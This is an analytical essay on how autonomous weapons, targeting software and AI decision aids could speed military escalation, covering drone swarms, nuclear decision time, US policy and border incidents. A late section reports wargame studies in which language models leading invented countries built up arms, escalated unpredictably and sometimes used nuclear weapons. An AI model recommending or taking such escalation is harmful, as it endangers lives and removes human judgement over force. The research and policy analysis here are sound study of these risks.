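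The evidence for other countries is thinner. The Straits Times credits Israel with the first combat swarm, which searched for Hamas rocket crews in Gaza in 2021, but says it is unclear how the drones communicated. AFP cites a CSIS report that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, though that system may not have been a swarm. TV Azteca's *Así operan los poderosos enjambres de drones autónomos* (2026) reproduces a social media post claiming that a single vehicle of China's Atlas system can control nearly 100 drones, but the post describes a demonstration, not combat.

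Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, writes that in its 2020 war with Armenia, Azerbaijan marked out zones in which its drones could select and attack targets without further human approval. It also flew remotely piloted biplanes towards Armenian air defences to make them switch on their radars and fire, then destroyed the exposed systems with other drones. Bolen is a US Army major who argues for large swarms, and his account doesn't show how many attacks in these zones went ahead without an operator. If his account is right, a state has already permitted such attacks in a war, at least against targets on the ground.

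### Autonomous air combat

In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The contest allowed only guns, and the program always knew its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot would not.

DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but the Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights. They were humans on the loop in nearly ideal conditions, because they could see outside, feel the aircraft move and intervene without a radio link, whereas an uncrewed fighter has no one aboard to do this.

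On 11 December 2025 the US Navy tested two jet-powered target drones over a sea range in California. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew them without a remote pilot. According to the Navy's own account, NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), a virtual F/A-18 acted as mission leader and assigned them patrol areas to guard. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". The Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet wrote that the operator was there only to supervise safety. The Navy's account doesn't include this detail or identify who, if anyone, approved the simulated attacks.

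The Air Force is further along with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 26 October 2026, several of them, Shield AI didn't disclose how many, flew as a group for the first time and practised fighting opponents beyond visual range, again using Hivemind (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). In an earlier flight, an F-22 coordinated the mission and sent general instructions to one of these jets, a YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready semi-autonomous aircraft by 2032, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

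### Distance, ammunition and batteries

A swarm's software can decide in milliseconds, but its drones still have to cover the distance to the opponent. The closing speed is the sum of both sides' speeds when they fly straight at each other:

| Distance apart | Small drones closing at 30 m/s | Jets closing at 500 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2 minutes 47 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 km | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |
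| 200 m | 7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

An operator who notices two swarms of small drones when they are 5 km apart has time to ask a superior what to do. With jets at the same distance, the operator has about as long as the Air France pilots needed just to recognise that their speed readings had failed.

Swarms can react to each other's movements in a much faster loop. A drone that accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² moves 2.5 m in a second, enough for a good sensor to notice. If both swarms respond to each such change within a second, they could go through dozens of rounds of manoeuvres as they approach each other. The manoeuvres themselves hurt nobody, but they could bring the swarms into firing range or make each look aggressive to the other.

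Missiles remove some of the protection that distance gives. A missile flying at 1,000 m/s needs 40 seconds to cover 40 km, but the other side's sensors may detect the launch almost at once, and its software can fire back before the missile arrives. Two groups of autonomous jets could therefore launch all their missiles within seconds. People might still have half a minute to call off the missiles, if both sides send the order and the missiles can receive it.

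The exchange then ends when the ammunition runs out. Four jets with two missiles each have only eight shots, and a small drone that attacks by ramming can be used only once. Suppose two swarms of 50 such drones meet, one side sends a single drone, and each reply is twice as large as the attack before it. The seventh volley would need 64 drones, but the side that attacked first would have only 29 left. Each volley takes about 17 seconds to fly 500 m at 30 m/s, so the doubling stops after less than two minutes.

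Endurance sets a longer limit, since a small electric drone usually flies for about half an hour. Northrop Grumman kept its OFFSET swarm going for up to three and a half hours, but it had ground crews to recover and maintain the vehicles. In a fight, the exchange could last longer and spread if each side's software automatically called in the next swarm along the border, although the new drones would need minutes to arrive.

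### Two patrols meet at a border

Suppose two hostile states at peace each patrol a disputed border with 50 small armed drones. The two swarms follow similar rules of self-defence. If unknown drones come within 1 km, a swarm gathers and moves to block them. It fires if they come within 200 m or fire first.

A navigation error takes the first swarm too close to the border. The second gathers and moves to block it. The first swarm's software registers this as a group of drones massing and approaching, so the first swarm also gathers and advances. The two swarms close at 30 m/s and go from 1 km apart to 200 m in about 27 seconds. Then one drone fires and warns the others, which join in. Each state's records would show that its own swarm had only defended itself.

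The scenario does fairly well against the five conditions for a runaway exchange, but several of the answers come from its assumptions:

| Condition | Does the scenario meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides respond automatically | Yes | Assumed |
| The loop is much faster than a person | Only at close range, or with jets | Physics |
| Each response triggers the next | Yes, if approaching or firing counts as a threat | Assumed |
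| The gain exceeds one | At first, if one drone's alarm sets off the whole swarm | Depends on secret rules |
| Nothing runs out early | No | Physics |

Self-defence rules can be less dangerous than this. If a swarm backs away when another approaches, the gain is below one and the two swarms end up further apart. A state might reject such a rule because an opponent could exploit it to gradually push the state's patrol back.

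It is easy to imagine an error starting the fight. Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes combat footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then turned away at the last minute. It is harder to show that any state runs patrols like these. Swarmer's drones attack ground positions in an open war, with an operator in charge. The Navy's December test comes closest, since its jets guarded patrol areas and responded to intruders, but the intruders were simulated. A state with such patrols would probably keep their firing rules secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

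A watchful operator could use the 27 seconds to order a retreat, but this would leave the swarm exposed if the other side didn't retreat too. Two states could agree beforehand on a minimum distance between patrols. Keeping small drones 5 km apart would give people nearly three minutes to react if the drones closed at 30 m/s, but jets closing at 500 m/s would have to stay more than 80 km apart for the same warning.

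### When only machines are lost

After the first minutes, both governments would have lost drones but no people. Some analysts expect this to calm the crisis, because leaders with no deaths to avenge can back down more easily. The best evidence for this view comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games and surveys, in which drone losses drew milder retaliation.

Real incidents mostly fit this. When Iran shot down the US surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Reaper crashed. The United States protested and resumed its flights, but did not retaliate with force. But in both cases only one aircraft was lost, and people had hours or days to choose a response. Losing 50 armed drones within two minutes could look like the opening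 of an attack, especially if they were the main way of watching that part of the border.

The opposing argument is that governments become careless because losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot. They send drones where they would never risk a pilot, and shoot down other states' drones with less hesitation. If each incident were half as likely to escalate with no people aboard, but there were three times as many incidents, the overall risk would rise by half. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, so it is uncertain which is larger, but the escalation over Syria in February 2018 did begin with a single drone.

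The calming effect also depends on people choosing the response and on nobody being near the machines. Uncrewed jets may fly close to the crewed fighters they escort, so a missile aimed at an escort could kill a pilot instead.

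## What keeps the rest of war slow, and is AI removing those brakes?

Most of war stays slow because forces need supplies, weapons take time to arrive, and someone usually has to approve an attack. AI can plan a supply convoy better, but the trucks still have to drive the distance. Approval is easier to speed up, and software already shortens the work before it. Approval is also the only one of these three brakes that a change of policy could remove, because a government could let software approve attacks.

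### Fuel, ammunition and empty launchers

The United States took more than five months to assemble the force that fought Iraq in 1991. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American paratroopers flew into Saudi Arabia within about a week, but they brought few heavy weapons. Tanks went by sea. The voyage from Georgia, where one of the first heavy divisions was based, is about 16,000 km through the Suez Canal, which takes 18 days at 20 knots (37 km/h). The air attack began on 17 January 1991 and the ground attack on 24 February.

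Tanks still need fuel after they arrive. An American Abrams holds about 1,900 litres and can drive roughly 425 km on a road, less across country. A standard Army fuel truck carries about 9,500 litres, enough for five tanks, so filling all 87 tanks of an armoured brigade takes 18 truckloads, not counting fuel for its other vehicles. In late February 2022, a Russian column up to 64 km long stalled north of Kyiv for more than a week, short of fuel and food and under Ukrainian attack.

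Warships run out of missiles faster than they run out of fuel. A US destroyer has 90 or 96 vertical launch cells, and the Navy normally reloads them in port because lowering a long, heavy canister into a narrow cell is dangerous on a moving ship. At an illustrative rate of three missiles an hour, a crane crew would take 32 hours to refill 96 cells. A destroyer that emptied its cells near Taiwan would also need about three days each way to reload in Guam, so it would be away for over a week. If it had to go to Hawaii, it would be away for nearly three weeks. The Navy is trying to shorten these absences, and in October 2024 the cruiser USS Chosin took on an empty missile canister at sea in a test of a new loading device.

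Supplies limit how long an exchange can last and how far it can grow. They don't slow its first hour, because units near a front usually have full tanks and magazines, and a destroyer can fire most of its missiles within minutes. AI doesn't change these limits much. It can predict which parts will fail or find better routes for fuel trucks, which might save days in a process that takes weeks.

### How long weapons take to arrive

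At typical speeds, a distance of 1,000 km takes between eleven minutes and more than a day to cover:

| Ship or weapon | Speed | Time to cover 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | 37 km/h | 27 hours |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 880 km/h | 68 minutes |
| Hypersonic missile | 1.5 km/s (about five times the speed of sound) | 11 minutes |

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly 10,000 km. One fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

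During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. It took effect two days later, while Soviet ships were still on their way. The slowness of the ships helped give both governments time to exchange messages, and Moscow time to turn ships back before they reached the blockade.

Distance slows an exchange only if each side waits for the other's weapons to arrive. If two states 1,000 km apart fire hypersonic missiles that take eleven minutes to land, and each waits for impact before replying, the loop time is at least 22 minutes. If both have satellites that detect a launch and software that fires back on detection, the loop time could fall to a minute or so. Each side could then fire several times before the first missile landed. People could use the remaining flight time to call the missiles off, but many missiles cannot receive such an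 order.

So far states have mostly left this choice to people, including with the weapons that make it most urgent.

### The minutes left for a nuclear decision

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the law doesn't require anyone else to agree. The president would have between six and ten minutes to decide during an attack, according to commonly quoted estimates. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

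Most of the 30-minute flight is taken up by steps other than the president's decision. Suppose that detecting and assessing the attack takes roughly eight minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes four, and sending the order and launching land-based missiles takes another eight. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide. If the attack came from a submarine 15 minutes away, the same steps would take longer than the flight.

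This deadline exists only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. Missile submarines at sea would very probably survive, so the president could wait, learn what had happened, and still retaliate. A country that doubts its weapons would survive has less freedom to wait. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that such countries are the most likely to accept risky kinds of automation (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system designed to pass on launch authority if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

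The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. Neither statement includes a means of verification or covers the software used to warn leaders that an attack is under way.

### What Petrov did with his minutes

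In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov received a false alarm because new satellites had reported sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. By his later account, he told his superiors about five minutes after the first alarm that the system had malfunctioned. He then waited for the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles several minutes later but detected none.

Petrov used those minutes to compare the warning with what he knew. He already doubted it because it showed only five missiles, and he could wait for data from a second kind of sensor. A similar check worked in November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live US warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar sites, looked at the satellite data, and found no missiles.

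A computer could also have rejected the warning if engineers had given it a rule to ignore attacks by fewer than fifty missiles, or to require confirmation by radar. But to write such a rule, they would have had to think of sunlit clouds, or something like them, in advance. Petrov had not foreseen the fault either, yet he could still notice that the warning made no sense.

His case is weaker evidence than writers make it out to be. He had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might well have doubted the warning too. He later said that some of his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack. Much of the story depends on his memory. It is also famous because it ended well, so it is poor evidence of how often people judge such warnings correctly.

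Having minutes to decide does not always prevent a mistake. In July 1988 the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had more time than Petrov needed, but they believed a fighter was descending towards the ship, even though the ship's own system had recorded the aircraft climbing.

### Who has to give permission

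A soldier under fire can usually shoot back without asking permission. A planned air strike takes much longer, because analysts have to identify the target and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers have to review the strike, and a commander with the right authority has to approve it. The US conventionally takes about 72 hours to turn such decisions into a day's flights, though crews can also attack targets that appear in the meantime. The head of government normally decides whether to launch a first attack on another state. A 2018 memorandum let the US president delegate more decisions about offensive cyber operations to the defence secretary. The rules for AI agents in these operations are still developing.

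People can weaken this brake without AI. Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella write in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, that the Trump administration has sidelined and fired lawyers who advised on targets. They add that it has almost completely dismantled the military's system for avoiding civilian casualties. Both are critics of the policy, but if they are right, approvals could now be faster even where the software has not changed.

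A state might also want to give up its power to decide. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that automatically fire at any vessel breaking the blockade. If Moscow had known this, it would have borne responsibility for starting a fight and might have been more reluctant to test the blockade. But the Soviets might have thought the threat was a bluff, and a malfunction could have set off the weapons. The threat also works only by removing the chance to reconsider, which both leaders needed.

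### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

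Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. These reviews may happen years before a battle, so they delay a weapon's arrival but don't affect how fast it fires.

The directive also contains something like a circuit breaker. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Testing must also cover adversaries who adapt, which should catch some bad interactions, although the testers won't have the adversary's software.

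The exemptions matter more for a flash war, because they largely coincide with the fast domains:

| Domain | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Outside the directive |
| Jamming | No senior review for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Missile defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard | No senior review if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment |
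| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | No senior review on the same terms |

The third row mentions attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to saturate a defence. These exemptions make sense for one side's defences, since Phalanx would be useless if it had to wait. The last row is more worrying because it could cover a supervised drone swarm that automatically shoots at whatever threatens its own drones, as both patrols did in the imagined border clash. Even if exempt from senior review, the swarm would still have to meet the rest of the directive, including the requirement for controls that allow appropriate human judgement.

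CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the text within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, although the Pentagon may have finished a new one without publishing it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders are personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations.

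A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger US and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing, or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval did not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

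Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding.

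There is even less to rely on internationally. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that diplomats have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. At UN talks in 2026, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from draft rules, including a requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Removing that requirement leaves both militaries free to stop verifying targets, though it doesn't prove that either will.

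### What targeting software speeds up

The Pentagon's best-known targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir helps run. It brings satellite images, drone video and other intelligence together on one screen, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and helps staff match them with weapons. This replaces a lot of searching, copying and phoning.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March 2026 that US forces were using AI against Iran. In a statement quoted in a CNA commentary, he said that advanced AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He was describing how staff sift data to inform their leaders, not how long a whole strike takes. The commentary also quotes a former Israeli agent who said it took sixty seconds to kill Iran's supreme leader on 28 February. That can only refer to the attack itself, since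 finding him and planning the killing must have taken far longer.

There are few figures for Maven's effect, and they are easy to misread. The Lowy Institute article claims that Maven makes targeting decisions ten times as fast without any loss of judgement, but gives no data. Jones and Kinsella cite 2024 Georgetown University research in which AI let the Army's 18th Airborne Corps do with 20 people what had taken 2,000. That compares staff numbers, not response times. The Georgetown study also described a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is hardly enough time to look at a picture and question what it shows.

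Suppose a strike used to take six hours to prepare, one to approve, and two for an aircraft to take off and reach the target. These times are illustrative:

| | Prepare | Approve | Reach the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Software prepares the target | 1 minute | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours 1 minute |
| Approval also takes 20 seconds | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 2 hours | About 2 hours |
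| Drone already overhead | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 1 minute | About 2 minutes |

In the second row, software makes preparation 360 times as fast, but the whole strike only three times as fast. Even instant approval would leave a two-hour flight. When American B-2 bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, they flew for about 18 hours from Missouri. In the last row, by contrast, the armed drone is already in place. Where forces keep many such drones over a front, approval may account for most of the remaining delay in an attack.

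Targeting software probably changes the number of strikes more than the speed of each. A staff that prepares ten times as many targets can keep aircraft busy all day. This can make a war more intense and give an opponent more to retaliate for, but the software doesn't control the retaliation. A closed loop could have formed only if Iran's forces had responded automatically to American strikes and Maven had responded automatically to those responses.

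US doctrine is beginning to allow for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual describes an expected shift from today's "human in the loop" systems to ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This comes from a chapter about the future, which also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

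### When approval takes 20 seconds

Human approval can become a formality in which the person no longer judges anything. The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

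At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten officers could do it in less than a day. With an error rate of one in ten, about 3,700 of those people would not have been militants. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its software helps analysts check information. The figures come from anonymous officers, though several of them gave accounts and those accounts were detailed.

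Nobody can judge much in 20 seconds, but time pressure isn't the only reason approvals become a formality. The officers who approved Lavender's targets could have taken longer, because the targets were not attacking them and, according to the same reporting, strikes often waited until a man had gone home for the night. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law objects more broadly that people in the loop "may only delay rather than prevent" escalation.

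Yet delay alone can slow a runaway exchange considerably. Suppose each side's weapons must wait 20 seconds for an officer who always approves. One full loop then takes at least 40 seconds. If a general needs ten minutes to notice the exchange and stop it, the loop can run up to 15 times, and with a gain of 1.1 per loop the exchange grows about fourfold. If only one side keeps such an officer, the loop can run 30 times and the exchange can grow about 17-fold. With no officers and a one-second loop, it could run 600 times, though one side would probably run out of weapons first.

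This defence of the formal approval is narrow. An officer who approves everything does not protect the people on the list, and a fourfold escalation may still be a disaster. The delay helps only if someone above the officer is watching and willing to order a stop. But whatever harm a system like Lavender can do, it is poor evidence for a flash war, because Hamas had no automated system that answered each strike, and Israeli leaders had days and weeks to change the campaign.

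The delay disappears if a commander approves a whole class of targets beforehand. Software can then attack anything it places in that class without an officer approving each strike, though the record may still show human authorisation for every one.

### Language models in a crisis

A government could also let AI advise on whether to escalate, or even make the decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave in that role. Eight copies of one model each led an invented country with its own history, goals and military strength. The researchers did not tell the models it was a simulation.

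Each game simulated 14 days, one per turn. On every turn a model wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, sent messages, and chose up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences, and the countries learned of one another's moves at the end of the day. Each game began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no conflict.

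All five models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training) showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began peacefully. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Sudden escalations were hard to predict. Rivera and colleagues warned that the results depended on their particular instructions and were not strong evidence about real decisions. Developers have since replaced all five models.

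Later studies used better comparisons and newer models. Max Lamparth, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

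Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports more alarming results. Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This suggests that a model may not stay calm when leaders have only minutes to decide.

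These games probably made escalation easier than it is in real life. The models had a list of escalatory options, nobody died, and no general or foreign minister objected. Human players also do things in war games that they would never do in office.

The wargame studies measured a tendency to escalate, not the speed of escalation. Rivera and colleagues set the pace of their games so that a country acted on one day, its rival responded on the next, and the first country could react on the third. A full loop took two simulated days, so a 14-day game had room for only six. The studies suggest that the gain in such exchanges may exceed one, but they do not establish the loop time.

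A government that let a language model decide could cut days of deliberation to seconds, but its ships, aircraft and troops would move no faster than before. The danger is greatest where weapons are already in place and need only an order, such as nuclear missiles. No state is publicly known to have given a language model the authority to make such decisions. If a model only advises, a person still decides, and may or may not resist a confident recommendation to escalate.

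### Automation that buys time

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can either speed up a decision or leave more time for it. It could process warnings sooner and send a leader's orders faster and more reliably, which would leave more time to think. It could also hide how a warning system reached its conclusion, or lead people to defer to it instead of using their own judgement. They note that simple rule-based automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to run such operations without human control.

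There are two ways a state could escalate without meaning to start a larger war. In accidental escalation, it never intended the act, for example because a weapon malfunctioned. In inadvertent escalation, it intended the act but did not know that its opponent would consider it a serious step up. More time helps with both, since a government can explain an accident or ask what its opponent's limits are, but if an automated system fires first, the government can explain only afterwards.

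The rough nuclear budget shows how automation could give the president more time to decide. If better software cut the eight minutes for detection and assessment to three, the president would have 15 minutes instead of ten. The extra five minutes could allow a check against a second set of sensors or a call to the other side's leader. But the president would be no better off if planners decided that faster warning allowed a faster launch, or if an opponent placed missiles closer because it expected a quicker response.

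Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then the US Air Force's head of strategy, raised much the same doubt at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adapting to Shorter Time Cycles in the United States Air Force* (2021). The Army had just tested Project Convergence, which linked sensors and weapons so that machines could identify targets and propose responses. The test suggested that automation could make the process about ten times as fast. The Army said this would give commanders more time, but Hinote wondered whether they would get that time and use it well.

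Hinote also questioned the popular reading of John Boyd's decision cycle, in which the faster side wins. Boyd had stressed that a commander needs feedback on what one action did before choosing the next. Hinote suggested that it might be worth giving up some speed to get that feedback, and called it dangerous to assume that faster is always better. Richard Hallion, a historian and adviser at the same workshop, thought a force could have both speed and feedback at different levels, because a unit that hits its target quickly may give its superiors longer to reflect.

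Hallion's arrangement works if the superiors can still decide whether there will be another strike. A missile defence that stops an incoming salvo gives a government hours to choose its response, but the government loses that choice if software fires back at the launch site just as fast.

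## Could a fast exchange in one domain set off another?

A fast exchange could spread from one domain to another, but as far as is publicly known, people still decide whether to shoot back. How serious a military flash crash could become depends largely on whether people keep control of that decision. If two jamming systems ran out of control, both sides' radars would be useless until someone switched the transmitters off. If the same exchange set off missiles, people could die within minutes.

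A chain of events takes at least as long as its slowest step, so a cascade can run at machine speed only along a path where no step waits for a person. Four such paths look plausible.

### A jammed drone in the wrong country

A radio-controlled drone usually has a rule for what to do if the link fails. It may return to base, circle until the signal comes back, continue its mission, or attack. Someone chooses the rule before take-off, so when a jammer cuts the link, the drone makes its next move without further human input.

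| Link | Automatic, human or unknown |
|---|---|
| A jammer blocks the drone's link or satellite navigation | Often automatic |
| The drone follows its rule | Automatic |
| The rule lets it attack a target nobody chose | Unknown for most militaries |
| A state that the drone hits retaliates | Human in known cases |

Returning is usually the safest rule for a drone that loses its link, though it can lead an enemy to the launch site. If the rule is to attack, jamming can lead directly to violence. For example, one side's drones might attack whatever they find when they lose their link, while the other side's jammers automatically cover a wider area when attacks increase. Wider jamming would then cut off more drones, and their attacks would widen the jamming again. This loop would cross from electronic warfare into lethal force with no person involved, though it would end when the drones ran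 out.

The 2012 text of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if communications fail. They may still attack targets chosen before the link failed. The rule does not cover fully autonomous weapons, which can choose targets with or without a link. The Pentagon updated the directive in 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

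Jamming apparently sent armed drones into countries outside the Ukraine war in 2026. Within about 48 hours in late March, Ukrainian drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that one drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station and another exploded in Latvia. Officials and analysts thought the likely cause was Russian jamming or false satellite-navigation signals, which can lead a drone into the wrong country while its navigation system shows it on its planned route.

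Russia may not have steered the drones anywhere. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and over that distance a heading error of 3 degrees puts a drone off course by

1,000 km × tan 3° ≈ 52 km.

Auvere is less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Satellite navigation normally corrects such errors, so blocking the signal alone could have sent the drone off course. Ukraine's foreign ministry later said that Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose, but Western officials in March described the incidents as accidents.

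The states the drones entered responded cautiously. Nobody intercepted any drones in March. Estonia's military commander, Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, said his forces could not engage if there was even a slight risk of the action carrying over into Russia. In May a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Ukraine apologised about two hours later (Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026)). NATO jets later shot down another drone over Latvia, where the defence ministry blamed Russian electromagnetic warfare, according to Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*. The incursions were still happening in November (Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026)).

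Even so, the political effects were considerable. Latvia's prime minister and defence minister resigned after a drone accidentally hit an empty oil refinery. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Latvia planned to let Ukraine launch drones from its territory, and threatened "just retribution".

The drones that hit Estonia and Latvia in March were Ukrainian but arrived from Russia. Automatic retaliation could have been disastrous, because a weapon that fired back along their path would have attacked Russia.

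### An intruder in the warning system

When part of a warning or command system fails, its owner has to work out whether the cause is a fault, a spy or the start of an attack. These can look alike at first, because an intruder needs much the same access to copy data as to destroy it. A cautious government might disperse its aircraft and put its missile crews on alert. An opponent that sees these preparations may then make its own.

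| Link | Automatic, human or unknown |
|---|---|
| Malicious software spreads and disables machines | Automatic |
| Defensive software disconnects more of the network | Automatic in some networks, unknown in warning systems |
| Commanders interpret the failure | Human |
| Forces go on alert or attack | Human, though orders given in advance may be secret |

A cyber-attack can also affect countries the attacker wasn't targeting. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that Ukraine's forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments publicly blamed Russia eleven weeks later, and none responded with force.

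A failure is more dangerous if the system serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls such systems entangled, and finds that in a conventional war, China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on them to weaken the opponent's non-nuclear operations. For example, an early-warning satellite can detect both a short-range missile heading for an airbase and a nuclear missile heading for a capital. Attackers who blind the satellite to protect their short-range missiles also prevent it from detecting nuclear ones.

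China and Russia may well mistake an attack on their warning systems for preparation for a strike on their nuclear weapons. They already worry that the United States could destroy much of their nuclear force with non-nuclear weapons and use missile defences to intercept any missiles that survived. The think tank CNAS (2017) expected the United States and Russia to have strong incentives to use cyber and anti-satellite weapons early in a conflict. It added that an attack by another state or a non-state group could also draw the two countries into a conflict neither intended.

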